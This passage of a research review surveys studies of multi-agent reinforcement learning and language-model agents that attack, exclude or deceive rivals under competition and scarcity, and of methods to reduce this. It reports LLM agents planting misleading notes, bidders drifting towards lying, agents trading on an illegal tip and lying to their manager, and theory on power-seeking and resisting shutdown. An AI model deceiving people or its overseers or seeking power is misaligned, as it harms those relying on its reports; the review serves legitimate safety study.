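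The recommendations are more relevant to deception. Agents in the competitive version more often told several others to take the same job while planning to do something else themselves. Successful agents split the reward, so two agents that both answer an 800-energy question get 400 each, and the agent that gave the advice has less competition for the other jobs. The bad advice could be a way to mislead, although a small model might also give it by mistake. Hansen and colleagues compare the two objectives here but don't report separate figures for 12 and 6 jobs, so their evidence points to an effect of competition and leaves open whether scarcity has one.

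The clearest lie in any of these simulations comes from *TerraLingua* (2026), in which agents search for food on a 50-by-50 grid, reproduce, and leave written notes that others can read. One agent left a note warning that food was sparse in the south. It wrote in its private reasoning that the note was there "to mislead others into thinking the south is sparse", so that it would have a clear path. The lie could work only because the other agents could not see the whole map.

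TerraLingua ran eight versions of its world, five times each, and used language models to label what agents did. Deception, killing and conflict were rare in all of them. In the version with plentiful food, agents were unusually aggressive, with 0.093 aggressive acts per agent, and more territorial than in the other versions. In Gathering, by contrast, agents were less aggressive when food was plentiful.

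Agents in the plentiful world also remembered 20 steps, while those in the standard version, which had scarce food, remembered one. A third version combined scarce food with the 20-step memory, so comparing it with the plentiful world isolates the effect of food. Populations in the scarce version lasted 755 steps on average, and those in the plentiful one lasted 419. The published discussion does not report how often agents lied in each version, only the general finding that deception was rare. Food was not the main influence on aggression. The highest rate, 0.12, came from a version with scarce food in which agents could not read one another's notes.

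### Bidding for a single contract

The bidding agents of Ying and colleagues are the closest example here to language models that learn to deceive. In each scenario, two bidders compete for one contract. After a session, a bidder reviews it and rewrites its own instructions. Its weights stay the same, so this is closer to taking notes than to reinforcement learning.

When the instructions did not mention deception, between 84% and 94% of single-round bids contained at least one falsehood, even before bidders rewrote anything. Since the deception rate had little room to rise, the number of falsehoods and the share of messages that contain them are more informative.

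When permitted to deceive, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max won 12% of contracts before the rewriting and 56% after, and its bids contained more falsehoods afterwards. Ying and colleagues also guided some agents towards honesty. They report that unguided agents drifted towards deception, and that deceptive strategies carried over to new scenarios better than honest ones.

But before the rewriting, permission to deceive made bidders lie more in all seven pairings of models when they argued over several rounds. It lowered the win rate in six pairings and didn't change it in the seventh. So Qwen may have won more contracts afterwards partly because it had learned to write better bids, with the lies as a side effect. Researchers could check this by removing the falsehoods from the winning bids and seeing how many the client still accepts.

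Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, a term from biology for a strategy that other strategies can't displace once it is common. One round of rewriting is too short to establish that, but it does show that agents can become more deceptive when they try to get better at winning.

The study doesn't show whether scarcity increases deception, because two bidders always competed for one contract. Another version could give the client enough work for both bidders and keep the bidders and their private information the same. If the bidders lied just as much, the pressure to make a good impression would explain the lying better than scarcity would.

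### How the studies compare

| Study | What changed | Do agents learn in the game? | Deception when supply is low | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson | Room for 1 to 6 of 7 agents | Yes, one number each | Not measured | Agents can't signal |
| de Avila-Armenta and colleagues | 9 or 7 agents on one side of the market | No, two learned beforehand | Not measured | Agents exchange only prices |
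| Bhandary and colleagues | Size of the shared biosphere | No | Little or no sign of a change | Changes of mind count as lies |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing on purpose; stock varied by itself | No | Manipulation more common, false claims about the same | Other causes possible |
| Hansen and colleagues | 12 or 6 jobs a day | No | Not reported separately | Six jobs are enough for five agents |
| *TerraLingua* | Scarce or plentiful food | No | Not reported separately | Few cases of deception |
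| Ying and colleagues | Chance to rewrite instructions | Yes, once, without changing weights | Not tested | Always one contract for two bidders |

Only Bhandary and colleagues and Li and colleagues give figures that relate deception to supply. Bhandary and colleagues have the better design because they set the supply themselves, but their comparison rests on five runs per version and a loose definition of lying. Li and colleagues have far more data, check it carefully, and find an association between supply and false claims that is close to zero. These results are weak evidence against a large effect of scarcity on outright lying by language models. They leave open a smaller effect, or an effect on pressure and misleading framing.

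Other factors had clearer effects. Permission to lie raised the rate from 44% to 65% in the sustainability game, a rival's earlier misconduct predicted more misconduct in the vending business, and telling agents to maximise their own energy led to more self-serving advice. All of these could occur without scarcity, so researchers testing whether scarcity matters will have to hold them fixed.

For language models, a good first test would be to empty some agents' storerooms at random in the vending simulation, so that poor management couldn't explain both the shortages and the worse emails. For agents that learn from reward, someone would first have to build a game in which they can both run short of apples and mislead one another about where the apples are.

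## Why these strategies emerge

Researchers have four main explanations for why agents learn to attack, exclude or mislead one another when their reward doesn't specify those acts. The behaviour may earn more reward, or it may be easier to learn than the alternatives. The other agents may keep changing the problem until the behaviour becomes useful. Control over resources and rivals may also help with almost any goal. A single attack in Gathering can fit all four explanations, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the game or the learner.

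### The behaviour pays

If an attack leads to more apples, Q-learning raises the estimated value of attacking and the agent attacks more. On this view, agents should attack only where it raises their discounted reward, and any competent learner with the same discount factor should end up with roughly the same behavior.

Agents in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce, which supports the claim about payoffs. But Leibo and colleagues also got different amounts of firing in the same game just by changing the size of the network, so the results don't support the claim about learners. Learners also fail to adopt behaviour that would earn them more reward. The agents in Fruit Market stopped handing each other fruit, although both would have gained from a swap.

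The emergence of a behaviour also does not prove that it benefits the agents. Most of the robot populations that Floreano and colleagues evolved still moved towards blue light after it had become a poor guide to food. Researchers need to measure the payoff separately, for instance by playing trained policies against each other.

### Some behaviours are easier to learn

An agent learns only from what it tries. If it picks at random among eight actions, it performs a particular two-step sequence on average once in 64 attempts and a particular six-step sequence about once in 262,000. It may therefore never earn a first reward for a behaviour that needs a long, exact sequence, even if that reward would be large.

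Leibo and colleagues argue that games differ in which behaviour is easiest to learn. Agents most easily learn to coexist peacefully in Gathering and to hunt alone in Wolfpack, so neither cooperation nor defection is inherently easier. In a narrow corridor, agents may have to learn both, cooperating by standing aside and defecting by blocking the way. The partner also matters, because it is hard to learn to cooperate with an agent that always attacks.

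If learnability matters, making a behaviour easier to carry out should make it more common even when its payoff stays the same. The network-size results fit this, but nobody predicted them. Learnability can't explain the effect of scarcity, because slow regrowth doesn't make a rival any easier to hit. Agents may also learn behaviours in 40 billion training steps that they can't learn in 40 million.

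### Each agent changes the problem for the others

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical one-player version of Go in which the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible. Once the player learns that the best plan is to place stones along the edge, there is nothing left to learn, whereas people have studied the two-player game for thousands of years.

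An autocurriculum is a sequence of problems that learners create for each other. When one agent adapts, the relative value of another agent's options changes, and that agent has to adapt in turn. An agent can explore without setting out to, because it keeps choosing the option that looks best and that option keeps changing. Each time it changes, the agent has to learn both which strategy to use and how to carry it out with elementary moves.

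If agents develop these strategies in response to their rivals' behaviour, each new strategy should appear after the rival behaviour that prompted it, and the sequence should stop if the rivals stop learning. A sequence of this kind occurred in the commons game, where agents became better at gathering and exhausted the apples, and the shortage then made tagging worthwhile.

The sequence can also repeat itself. If a guard learns to watch the north patch, the gatherer goes south. The guard follows, the gatherer returns north, and this can continue forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. Agents that forget how to beat old opponents are prone to such loops, so researchers often train agents against a varied set of earlier versions as well as the latest one. Leibo, Hughes and colleagues expect the sequence to end near an equilibrium in games with few possible strategies.

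### Six stages of hide-and-seek

The best-known demonstration of an autocurriculum is *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), by Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. They trained two teams of one to three agents each to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. The world contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and walls and rooms that change from episode to episode.

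An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and nobody earns anything. After that, each hider gets 1 point per step if all the hiders are out of sight and loses 1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the reverse. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far outside the play area. They can move, grab an object, or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Agents get no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

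| Stage | What the agents learn | Approximate episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chasing | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | From the start |
| 2. Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and hide inside | 25 million |
| 3. Ramps | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building | 110 million |
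| 5. Box surfing | Seekers bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, and ride it to the fort | 380 million |
| 6. Surfing defence | Hiders lock all the ramps and boxes they aren't using, then build | Later still |

Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last strategy to emerge, but agents then learned box surfing, which works because of a quirk in the simulation. An agent can push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, so if it grips the box underneath it, the box moves too.

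In a separate measurement, the standard setup needed 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps) to reach stage 4, which took 34 hours. That is about 800 times as many steps as the agents in Gathering had. The network had 1.6 million adjustable weights. With batches (the amount of experience behind each update) a quarter of the standard size or smaller, training never converged. During training, the network that estimated future reward could see the whole world, although the agents themselves could not. Without this help, the agents did not get past stage 3 in the available computing time.

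The number of stages also depended on how much the training environments varied. With random walls and rooms, all six stages appeared even when each team always had one agent. Without walls, four stages appeared when team sizes varied and only two when each team had one agent, and in some of these versions the hiders carried boxes around as shields. The autocurriculum therefore depends on learnability here, since opponents that keep adapting lead to new behaviour only if the environment and the learner allow it.

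The stages in which hiders put tools out of the seekers' reach are among the clearest examples of agents learning to deny rivals a resource. In a simpler version of the game, where ramps can't be locked, the hiders drag the ramp into a room and block the doors with boxes. They have no use for a ramp, so this is close to hoarding in the strict sense. But each point the hiders gain is a point the seekers lose, so the game rewards depriving the other team much more directly than a game that rewards agents for collecting apples.

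In one of the variants with food, hiders could eat pellets in the middle of the map, but only while hidden, and each eaten pellet reappeared elsewhere in the central area. When the side of that area was a sixth of the map's width, hiders learned to build a fort around all of it after 15 billion steps of experience. When it was a fifth, they needed 45 billion steps. When it was a quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. The larger fort may have been too hard to discover, or eight boxes may not have been enough to make it worthwhile.

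The hide-and-seek variant closest to a resource game rewarded seekers for collecting 50 food pellets and penalised hiders by the same amount. Baker and colleagues hoped the hiders would build a large fort over the food. They were surprised when, after about 70 billion steps, the hiders instead learned to suppress the seekers without a weapon, by pushing them into a corner before the seekers could move and then walling them in with boxes.

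### What the hide-and-seek agents had learned

Baker and colleagues tested whether these agents had acquired general skills by giving them five new tasks. They compared the agents with untrained networks and with networks trained on a novelty reward, which an agent earns by reaching situations it has rarely visited.

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Better than both comparison groups |
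| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Better than both |
| Place boxes on marked sites | Better than both |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than novelty training |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained networks, but slower to learn |

The advantages were modest. The most informative result is that agents with long practice at building forts had no head start on building a shelter. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents reused what they had learned about representing the world, but that their skills were too tied to hide-and-seek to carry over. Agents from stage 6 did about 20% better than agents from stage 1 at locking a box and returning, which suggests that memory improved over the stages. The agents' ability to handle objects in the new tasks did not correlate with stage.

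Reward was a poor indicator of which strategies the agents had learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence against surfing, probably because teams of one or two hiders often did not have time to lock every box.

### Resources and options help with most goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different goals will probably pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation or acquiring resources, because these are useful for so many ends. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

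They measure how much an agent can achieve from a state, whatever its goal turns out to be:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could get from state $s$ under $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward just for being in $s$, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

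In a small example, an agent at a fork can go left to a yard it can never leave, or go right to two neighbouring patches and then move between them or stay in either. Each of these three places gives a reward per step, drawn at random between 0 and 1.

In the yard, the agent has to accept whatever reward it gets, which averages 1/2, so the yard's POWER is 1/2. From either patch, the agent can settle in the better of the two. The better of two random draws averages 2/3, so each patch's POWER is 2/3.

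The right path is also optimal for more goals. Suppose the three rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are six ways to assign them to the three places, and four of these put 0.9 on one of the two patches on the right. A patient agent therefore does best by going right in those four cases and left in the other two. The same holds for any three different rewards.

Turner and colleagues generalise this. Roughly, if the futures open to an agent after one choice contain a relabelled copy of those open after another, the first choice is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of the rewards. For agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, paths that lead to more possible final situations tend to be optimal. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while surviving keeps thousands of outcomes open, so surviving is optimal for most reward functions, including many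 unrelated to the game's score.

The theorem is limited to optimal policies for a single agent that sees the whole state, whereas real agents learn imperfect policies. It counts all rearrangements of the rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues also describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals. In apple games the reward is already known, so a researcher can work out directly whether one point per apple favours attacking, without asking what most rewards would favour. Instrumental value is more useful for explaining why similar behaviour appears in games with different rewards.

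Others doubt how far such results reach. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) proves that any notion of power that could serve as a convergent goal leaves some of the options an agent might face unranked. A boat and a ladder, for example, each give access to places the other doesn't, and neither clearly gives more power. When options are unranked, knowing that an agent seeks power doesn't help predict its choice. The same paper notes that Benson-Tilsen and Soares's earlier model of resource gathering assumes a world divided into regions with particular rules for how resources grow, so the model gives only limited support to a claim about agents in general. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the instrumental convergence thesis strong enough to support the argument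 that power-seeking AI poses a significant existential risk.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. Farmers in Fruit Market carried very little when they faced no hunger penalty. If resources were always worth having, they should have accumulated them whenever they could.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They add that they don't yet have a formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from others. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Stavrianos works out one case. The post defines a player's POWER as the most reward it could expect, averaged over its possible goals, if the other players kept their current strategies.

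In games where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the players' POWER adds up to at least that total, and equals it only at an equilibrium.

Suppose two agents compete for 10 apples, and each chooses north or south. If they choose the same patch, agent A gets all the apples. If they choose different patches, agent B gets them. If both always go north, A gets 10 and can't do better, so A's POWER is 10. B gets nothing but could get 10 by switching to south, so B's POWER is also 10, and their POWER sums to 20. At the equilibrium, each chooses at random and neither can expect more than 5, so their POWER sums to 10.

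The extra 10 in the first case comes from B's mistake, which is counted twice, once in what A currently wins and again in what B could win by playing better. As agents improve, such mistakes disappear and the sum shrinks to the fixed supply. From then on, one agent can gain POWER only if another loses it.

This suggests a link with scarcity. In the invented poor orchard from earlier, two agents together gather no more than one would alone, so what one takes the other loses. In the rich orchard, they gather twice as much. Scarcity therefore moves the game towards a fixed total. The link is only approximate, because Stavrianos treats games in which each player acts once, and because the total in the commons game depends on how the agents behave.

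### Habit or intention

In game theory, a strategy is a rule for choosing actions, which doesn't imply that an agent deliberates. Whether these agents have intent is more contentious. Leibo and colleagues point out that Q-learning belongs to a class of methods that many scientists consider the leading theory of how animals form habits. They conclude that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit". On this view, an agent fires at a rival much as a rat presses a lever, because the action has led to reward in similar situations before.

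The opposing view looks at how behaviour responds to change. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this to test for intention in the same way as the causal definition of deception. The test guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system still behaves as before.

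The test covers means as well as ends. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip either step if that step's result were already certain. They prove that an agent can intend an outcome in this sense only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects its reward. Tagging a rival meets both conditions.

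They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must reach a coin. In the standard version, the coin is always at the far right end of the level. When researchers placed a coin in front of an agent trained on this version, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end, so it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course for the coin, though the two agents would look the same in the original levels.

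Whether an agent in Gathering passes the test may depend on whether it is still learning. Suppose a rival is about to vanish for 25 steps, whether or not the agent fires. A trained agent that has stopped learning sees the same picture as usual, so it would probably fire anyway and fail. An agent that kept learning in a world where rivals vanish by themselves would find that firing wastes a step, and should stop. The finished policy, unlike the learning process, doesn't adapt to the effect of firing, so it seems fair to call it a habit, even though it exists because of what firing does to rivals.

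Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the test can ascribe intention to a very broad range of systems. They prove that it matches a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and goals when the agent would act optimally under every possible change and changes its behaviour only to gain reward, but they note that real systems may not meet these conditions exactly. The test can also identify the wrong reason for an action. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate instructions for making an explosive, it complied, but it refused when they added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user. A more natural explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more suspicious.

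### How researchers test an explanation

The simplest method is to vary one feature of the game and keep everything else the same, as Leibo and colleagues did with regrowth time. This can show that scarcity causes more firing, but not how it does so.

Researchers can also test whether an action matters by removing it, as Perolat and colleagues did when they disabled the beam in the commons game. This test doesn't show why the action matters.

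Swapping opponents is the most direct test of the autocurriculum explanation. A researcher could freeze the hide-and-seek seekers at stage 1 and train new hiders against them. If hiders lock away ramps only because seekers have learned to use them, the new hiders may build forts but should not lock away ramps. Swaps also reveal behaviour that works only with familiar partners. For example, the negotiating agents beat their training partner but did worse against people.

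Another option is to change what an agent can see or affect. When training agents in their war game, Sahbane and colleagues cut the link between the signaller's move and the target's response. The signaller then learned the honest policy, which supports the view that it had bluffed because of the bluff's effect on the target.

Many researchers who want agents to represent their partners add a separate part to the network and train it for that purpose. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) reports that agents whose networks have a memory can learn to model their partners without this addition, but only when it matters. This is relevant to deception because modelling a partner is a step towards theory of mind.

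*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents in a predator-prey game. A predator gains 1 point when it touches a prey, and the prey loses 1. Agents receive small penalties for moving and turning, and no reward for staying together. In an open world with predators, the prey still learned to line up and move closer together.

Mi and colleagues first estimated how much each input, such as the position of the nearest predator, contributed to an agent's actions. An input can contribute without being necessary, so they also retrained agents with inputs hidden and treated an input as critical if the group behaviour collapsed without it.

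They then placed an imaginary prey at every point on the map and recorded how the trained network would turn there. The real agents couldn't see the imaginary prey, so it didn't disturb them. The map showed that prey head for the lines where two predators are equally close, and that the network steers differently on either side of a line. Prey that left a line soon came back. The pattern held for different numbers of agents and different speeds. This offers a simple explanation for the herd, that each prey steers by the predators and the prey end up together because they all head for the same lines.

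The map shows what the network would do in each place, but not how it computes the answer. In a second task, where robots had to fill a target shape, Mi and colleagues instead mapped the network's estimates of future reward. The highest estimates were at the empty centre and moved outwards as it filled up.

The same method would work well in Gathering because a Q-network estimates a value for every action. A researcher could place an imaginary agent on each square near a rival and compare the value of firing with that of the next best action, both where apples are plentiful and where they are scarce. If agents attack because it increases their reward, the advantage of firing should grow with scarcity when a rival is in range and stay near zero when no rival is around. This would also distinguish attacks from shots that agents fire only because no other action is more useful.

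## Changes that reduce suppression and deception

The most informative attempts to reduce suppression and deception change only the reward, how an agent learns, or how a potential victim responds. The games with bartering or tolerated theft differ from Gathering in too many ways to show which change matters. Even when an experiment changes only one thing, a fall in attacks or lies can be misleading, because the behaviour may have taken another form or may return when the agents meet an unfamiliar opponent.

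### Penalising unequal rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues changed the reward in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They borrowed a model from economics in which people dislike earning less than others and also dislike earning more. Each agent learns from

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0)$$

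where $r_i$ is the agent's reward from the game, $N$ is the number of agents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The quantity $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards fade. At each step it becomes $\gamma\lambda e_i + r_i$, where $\lambda$ controls how fast they fade. The running total is necessary because agents rarely eat at the same moment. The researchers compare the first penalty to envy and the second to guilt, and got their best results with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

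Suppose two agents have running totals of 3 and 1, and neither eats on this step. The envy penalty for the poorer agent is 5 × 2 = 10. The guilt penalty for the richer one is 0.05 × 2 = 0.1.

In these games, the beam takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target, but the target stays in play. If the poorer agent has only the envy penalty and hits the richer one, the target's total drops to −47 and the envy penalty disappears, so the shooter scores −1 for the step instead of −10. An envious agent therefore has a reason to attack a richer neighbour even if it gains no extra apples.

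Hughes and colleagues tested the two penalties separately in groups of five. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clear waste from a river, and cleaning earns no reward. With the guilt penalty, two of the five agents cleaned consistently and the group collected many apples. The envy penalty didn't help, probably because fining an agent for not cleaning doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, the guilt penalty helped only slightly, but the envy penalty helped a lot, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent policed the others by fining them for taking too many apples, and they learned to hold back. The apples lasted longer, but suppression continued, and the group lost a huge amount to fines.

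When the researchers delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that agents overharvest partly because they learn poorly from consequences that arrive much later, and that an immediate penalty makes up for this.

The envy penalty can also lead agents to destroy resources. In a small two-player game, one agent started with half as many apples as the other and could press a button that removed the other's uneaten apples. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, but envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples. The guilt penalty works only if most of the group has it, because a selfish agent can leave the cleaning to the others.

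### Later tests of inequity aversion

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) retests inequity aversion with a newer learning algorithm. In one version, agents see each other's rewards, as they did in the original experiments. In another, each agent learns to predict its own reward, uses that predictor to estimate the others' rewards from what it sees them do, and adds an estimate of what they are about to earn. The table shows the group's average total reward per episode over eight runs.

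| Game | No penalty | Inequity aversion, rewards visible | Inequity aversion, rewards estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 3 agents | 373 | 820 | 664 |
| Cleanup, 5 agents | 248 | 964 | 1,353 |
| Cleanup, 7 agents | 313 | 345 | 1,006 |
| Harvest, 7 agents | 211 | −1,935 | 271 |

The original version nearly quadrupled the harvest in Cleanup with five agents but gained almost nothing with seven. In Harvest it failed badly, with a mean group total of −1,935 and a 95% interval of ±4,576. Only fines can push a group's total below zero, so some agents must have fired at each other a great deal. Eight runs would give almost exactly this mean and interval if seven of them earned close to nothing and one lost about 15,500 points from roughly 300 hits in an episode. If so, agents hardly harvested in most runs, and the heavy losses from firing came in a single run.

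Estimated rewards worked better in Cleanup with five agents, where the poorest agent's return rose from 96 to 252. Mohamed and colleagues explain that an agent that has just cleaned the river looks poor, although apples will soon grow for it. An agent with a strong guilt penalty therefore stops eating when it should keep eating. Counting expected earnings removes most of this false gap in earnings.

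This version also has limits. In Harvest with seven agents, tuning selected a weaker envy penalty, so the agents had little reason to fire, but the poorest agent got almost nothing. With nine agents, the group's total fell to −5,735. When agents could see only part of the map, the estimates of future earnings were misleading and cooperation collapsed.

Smaller studies also have mixed results. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively in four-agent Cleanup. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) reports that agents whose reward combined altruism with fairness earned significantly more than inequity-averse agents in two-agent Cleanup.

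The agents above all got the same reward for an apple, but *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents in Harvest 0.5 points per apple and another five 1.5 points. With inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind whatever they did and learned to stop moving. The paper also tested a related reward that penalises an agent when its share strays from a target. Under that reward, the two groups fired about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were aiming at the high earners, because the reward, though designed to make agents fairer, gave them a reason to attack anyone who earned more.

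Their main remedy is to measure each agent against its own record:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

Here $e_i^{\min}$ and $e_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. A low earner at 1 on a range of 0 to 2 and a high earner at 3 on a range of 0 to 6 both score 0.5, so neither receives a penalty. With this change and two smaller ones, the difference in time out of play disappeared, and the inequity-averse agents fired less.

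### Adding trust and leaving the reward alone

Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, kept each agent's selfish reward and changed how the agent responds to experience. Each agent carries a trust value $T$ between −1 and 1, which it updates as follows:

1. It turns what it has just observed into two numbers, support $s$ (from 0 to 1) and harm $d$ (0 or more). Support might depend on how much food is left, for example.
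2. It changes its trust by $a s - b d + c(\bar{T} - T)$, where $\bar{T}$ is its long-run average trust and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed weights. Trust stops at −1 and 1.
3. If its trust has been fluctuating, it raises its exploration rate by 10%, to at most 90%. Otherwise it lowers the rate by 0.5%.
4. If its trust is above 0.5 and the situation looks stable, it mostly does what has worked before. Otherwise it mostly explores.

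This example uses invented weights of $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0.1$, and an agent whose trust is 0.5 and whose average is 0.4. An outcome with support 0.8 and no harm raises trust by 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, to 0.65. If the next outcome has support 0.1 and harm 1, and the average has barely moved, trust falls by about 0.3, to roughly 0.35, and the agent goes back to exploring.

The method adds no reward for cooperating, but the designers choose what counts as support and harm in each game. They can therefore steer agents towards sparing a resource without changing the reward.

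Over 30 runs in a grid world where harvested tiles need time to recover, agents with trust still competed for the same spots, but less often than agents using the same learner without trust. Fewer tiles were out of use, and more of the resource remained at the end of each episode.

In the harsher Tower game, four agents live on four floors, and a platform with four units of food moves down from the top. Each agent can take zero, one or two units, and earns a point per unit or loses a point if it starves. The agents change floors at random after each round. Agents with trust had a success rate above 90%, while ordinary Q-learners never cooperated stably. When Chen and colleagues forced every agent to take two units for the first 200 episodes, the success rate began near zero and passed 90% after about 3,000 episodes.

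That recovery is better evidence than the main run, where success was high from the start, possibly because the initial settings already favoured restraint. The comparison with Q-learning is also uneven, because the Q-learners kept acting at random 10% of the time, and in a tower with exactly enough food, one random double helping can leave another agent without enough.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma tested the agent against unfamiliar opponents. The agent started afresh in each 500-round match. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. The opponents included players that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or copied the agent's last move, and two that switched behaviour partway through. The agent with trust had the highest success rate, which was the share of matches in which an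 agent averaged more than 2.5 points a round.

This score doesn't separate cooperation from exploitation. Against a random player, always cooperating averages 1.5 points and always defecting averages 3, so an agent has to defect most of the time to succeed. Against a player that always defects, no agent can average more than 1.

The opponents that switched also followed a fixed schedule, and an opponent that learned the trust rule might do more damage. Suppose cooperation counts as support of 1, defection counts as harm of 1, and the long-run average is left out. With the invented weights, a partner that repeatedly cooperates three times and then defects once raises trust by 0.6 and lowers it by 0.3 in each cycle, so trust keeps rising. If the agent keeps cooperating, the partner averages 3.5 points a round and the agent only 2.25.

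### Noticing that an opponent doesn't fit

A potential victim can also protect itself. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for agents that are too simple to understand how an opponent is fooling them. Such an agent can still notice that the opponent doesn't behave like any kind of opponent it knows.

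The main example is a 12-round bargaining game. In each round, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver's model includes senders that make random offers and senders that respond to refusals. Refusing a random sender doesn't improve its later offers, so the receiver accepts anything it offers. A deceptive sender exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer, so that it looks random, and then offering very little.

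The defence compares the sender with each type in the receiver's model, using two tests:

- **Pattern.** The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that type and compresses each with gzip, a standard file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more. The sender fails if its own sequence compresses unusually well or badly.
- **Reward.** The receiver simulates how much it would have earned from that type. The sender fails if the actual total is unusually high or low.

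The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. If no type is left, it concludes that the sender is outside its model and refuses every later offer, even though this leaves it worse off.

For example, a random sender that picks evenly from 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1 gives away about 3 units in six rounds. A deceiver that offers 0.6 once and then 0.1 five times gives away 1.1. If the receiver accepts only totals between the 30th and 70th percentiles for a random sender, which is about 2.6 to 3.4 after six rounds, it rejects the deceiver's total.

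With that range for the reward test and a looser pattern test, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40%. The sender still deceived the receiver by pretending to be random, but it varied its offers and made some better ones. Once honest-looking offers were no longer worthwhile, it set off the alarm. This was a demanding trial because Alon and colleagues gave the sender full knowledge of the tests.

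The drawback is false alarms, because a range from the 30th to the 70th percentile excludes about 60% of truly random senders at any one check, and the receiver checks every round. In the simulations, strict settings sharply lowered the receiver's earnings from random senders. Some settings also halved its earnings from the deceptive sender because the game ended early.

The defence needs a good model of honest opponents but not of the deceiver, so it should work against some unfamiliar opponents. However, it can't distinguish a deceiver from an honest player whose behaviour its designers failed to anticipate. The deterrent effect may also be weaker against learners. The sender in these simulations calculated in advance that the receiver would retaliate, whereas a Q-learner would have to trigger the alarm repeatedly to find out.

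### Training teams of language models to be honest

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that manage a share portfolio and receive an illegal tip about a merger. The models decide whether to trade, then report to a manager and answer a follow-up question. Their instructions don't tell them to use the tip or hide it. Across seven models, a single agent traded on the tip and kept lying about it in 31% of runs. Teams of three did so in 62% of runs, with one agent gathering information, one recommending a strategy and one deciding.

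The researchers' training method, PACT, has three steps. They train a small model on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading. They train a larger model on the same examples. The larger model then writes its own answers to new prompts, and at each word the training pulls its probabilities towards those of the small model by reducing

$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities that the large and small models give to word $v$. Suppose the next word is either "no", which would be a lie, or "yes". If the large model gives "no" a probability of 0.8 and the small one gives it 0.1, the sum is about 1.36. If the large model lowers its probability to 0.3, the sum falls to about 0.15.

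| Runs with a lie that survived the follow-up question | Before training | After honesty examples | After PACT |
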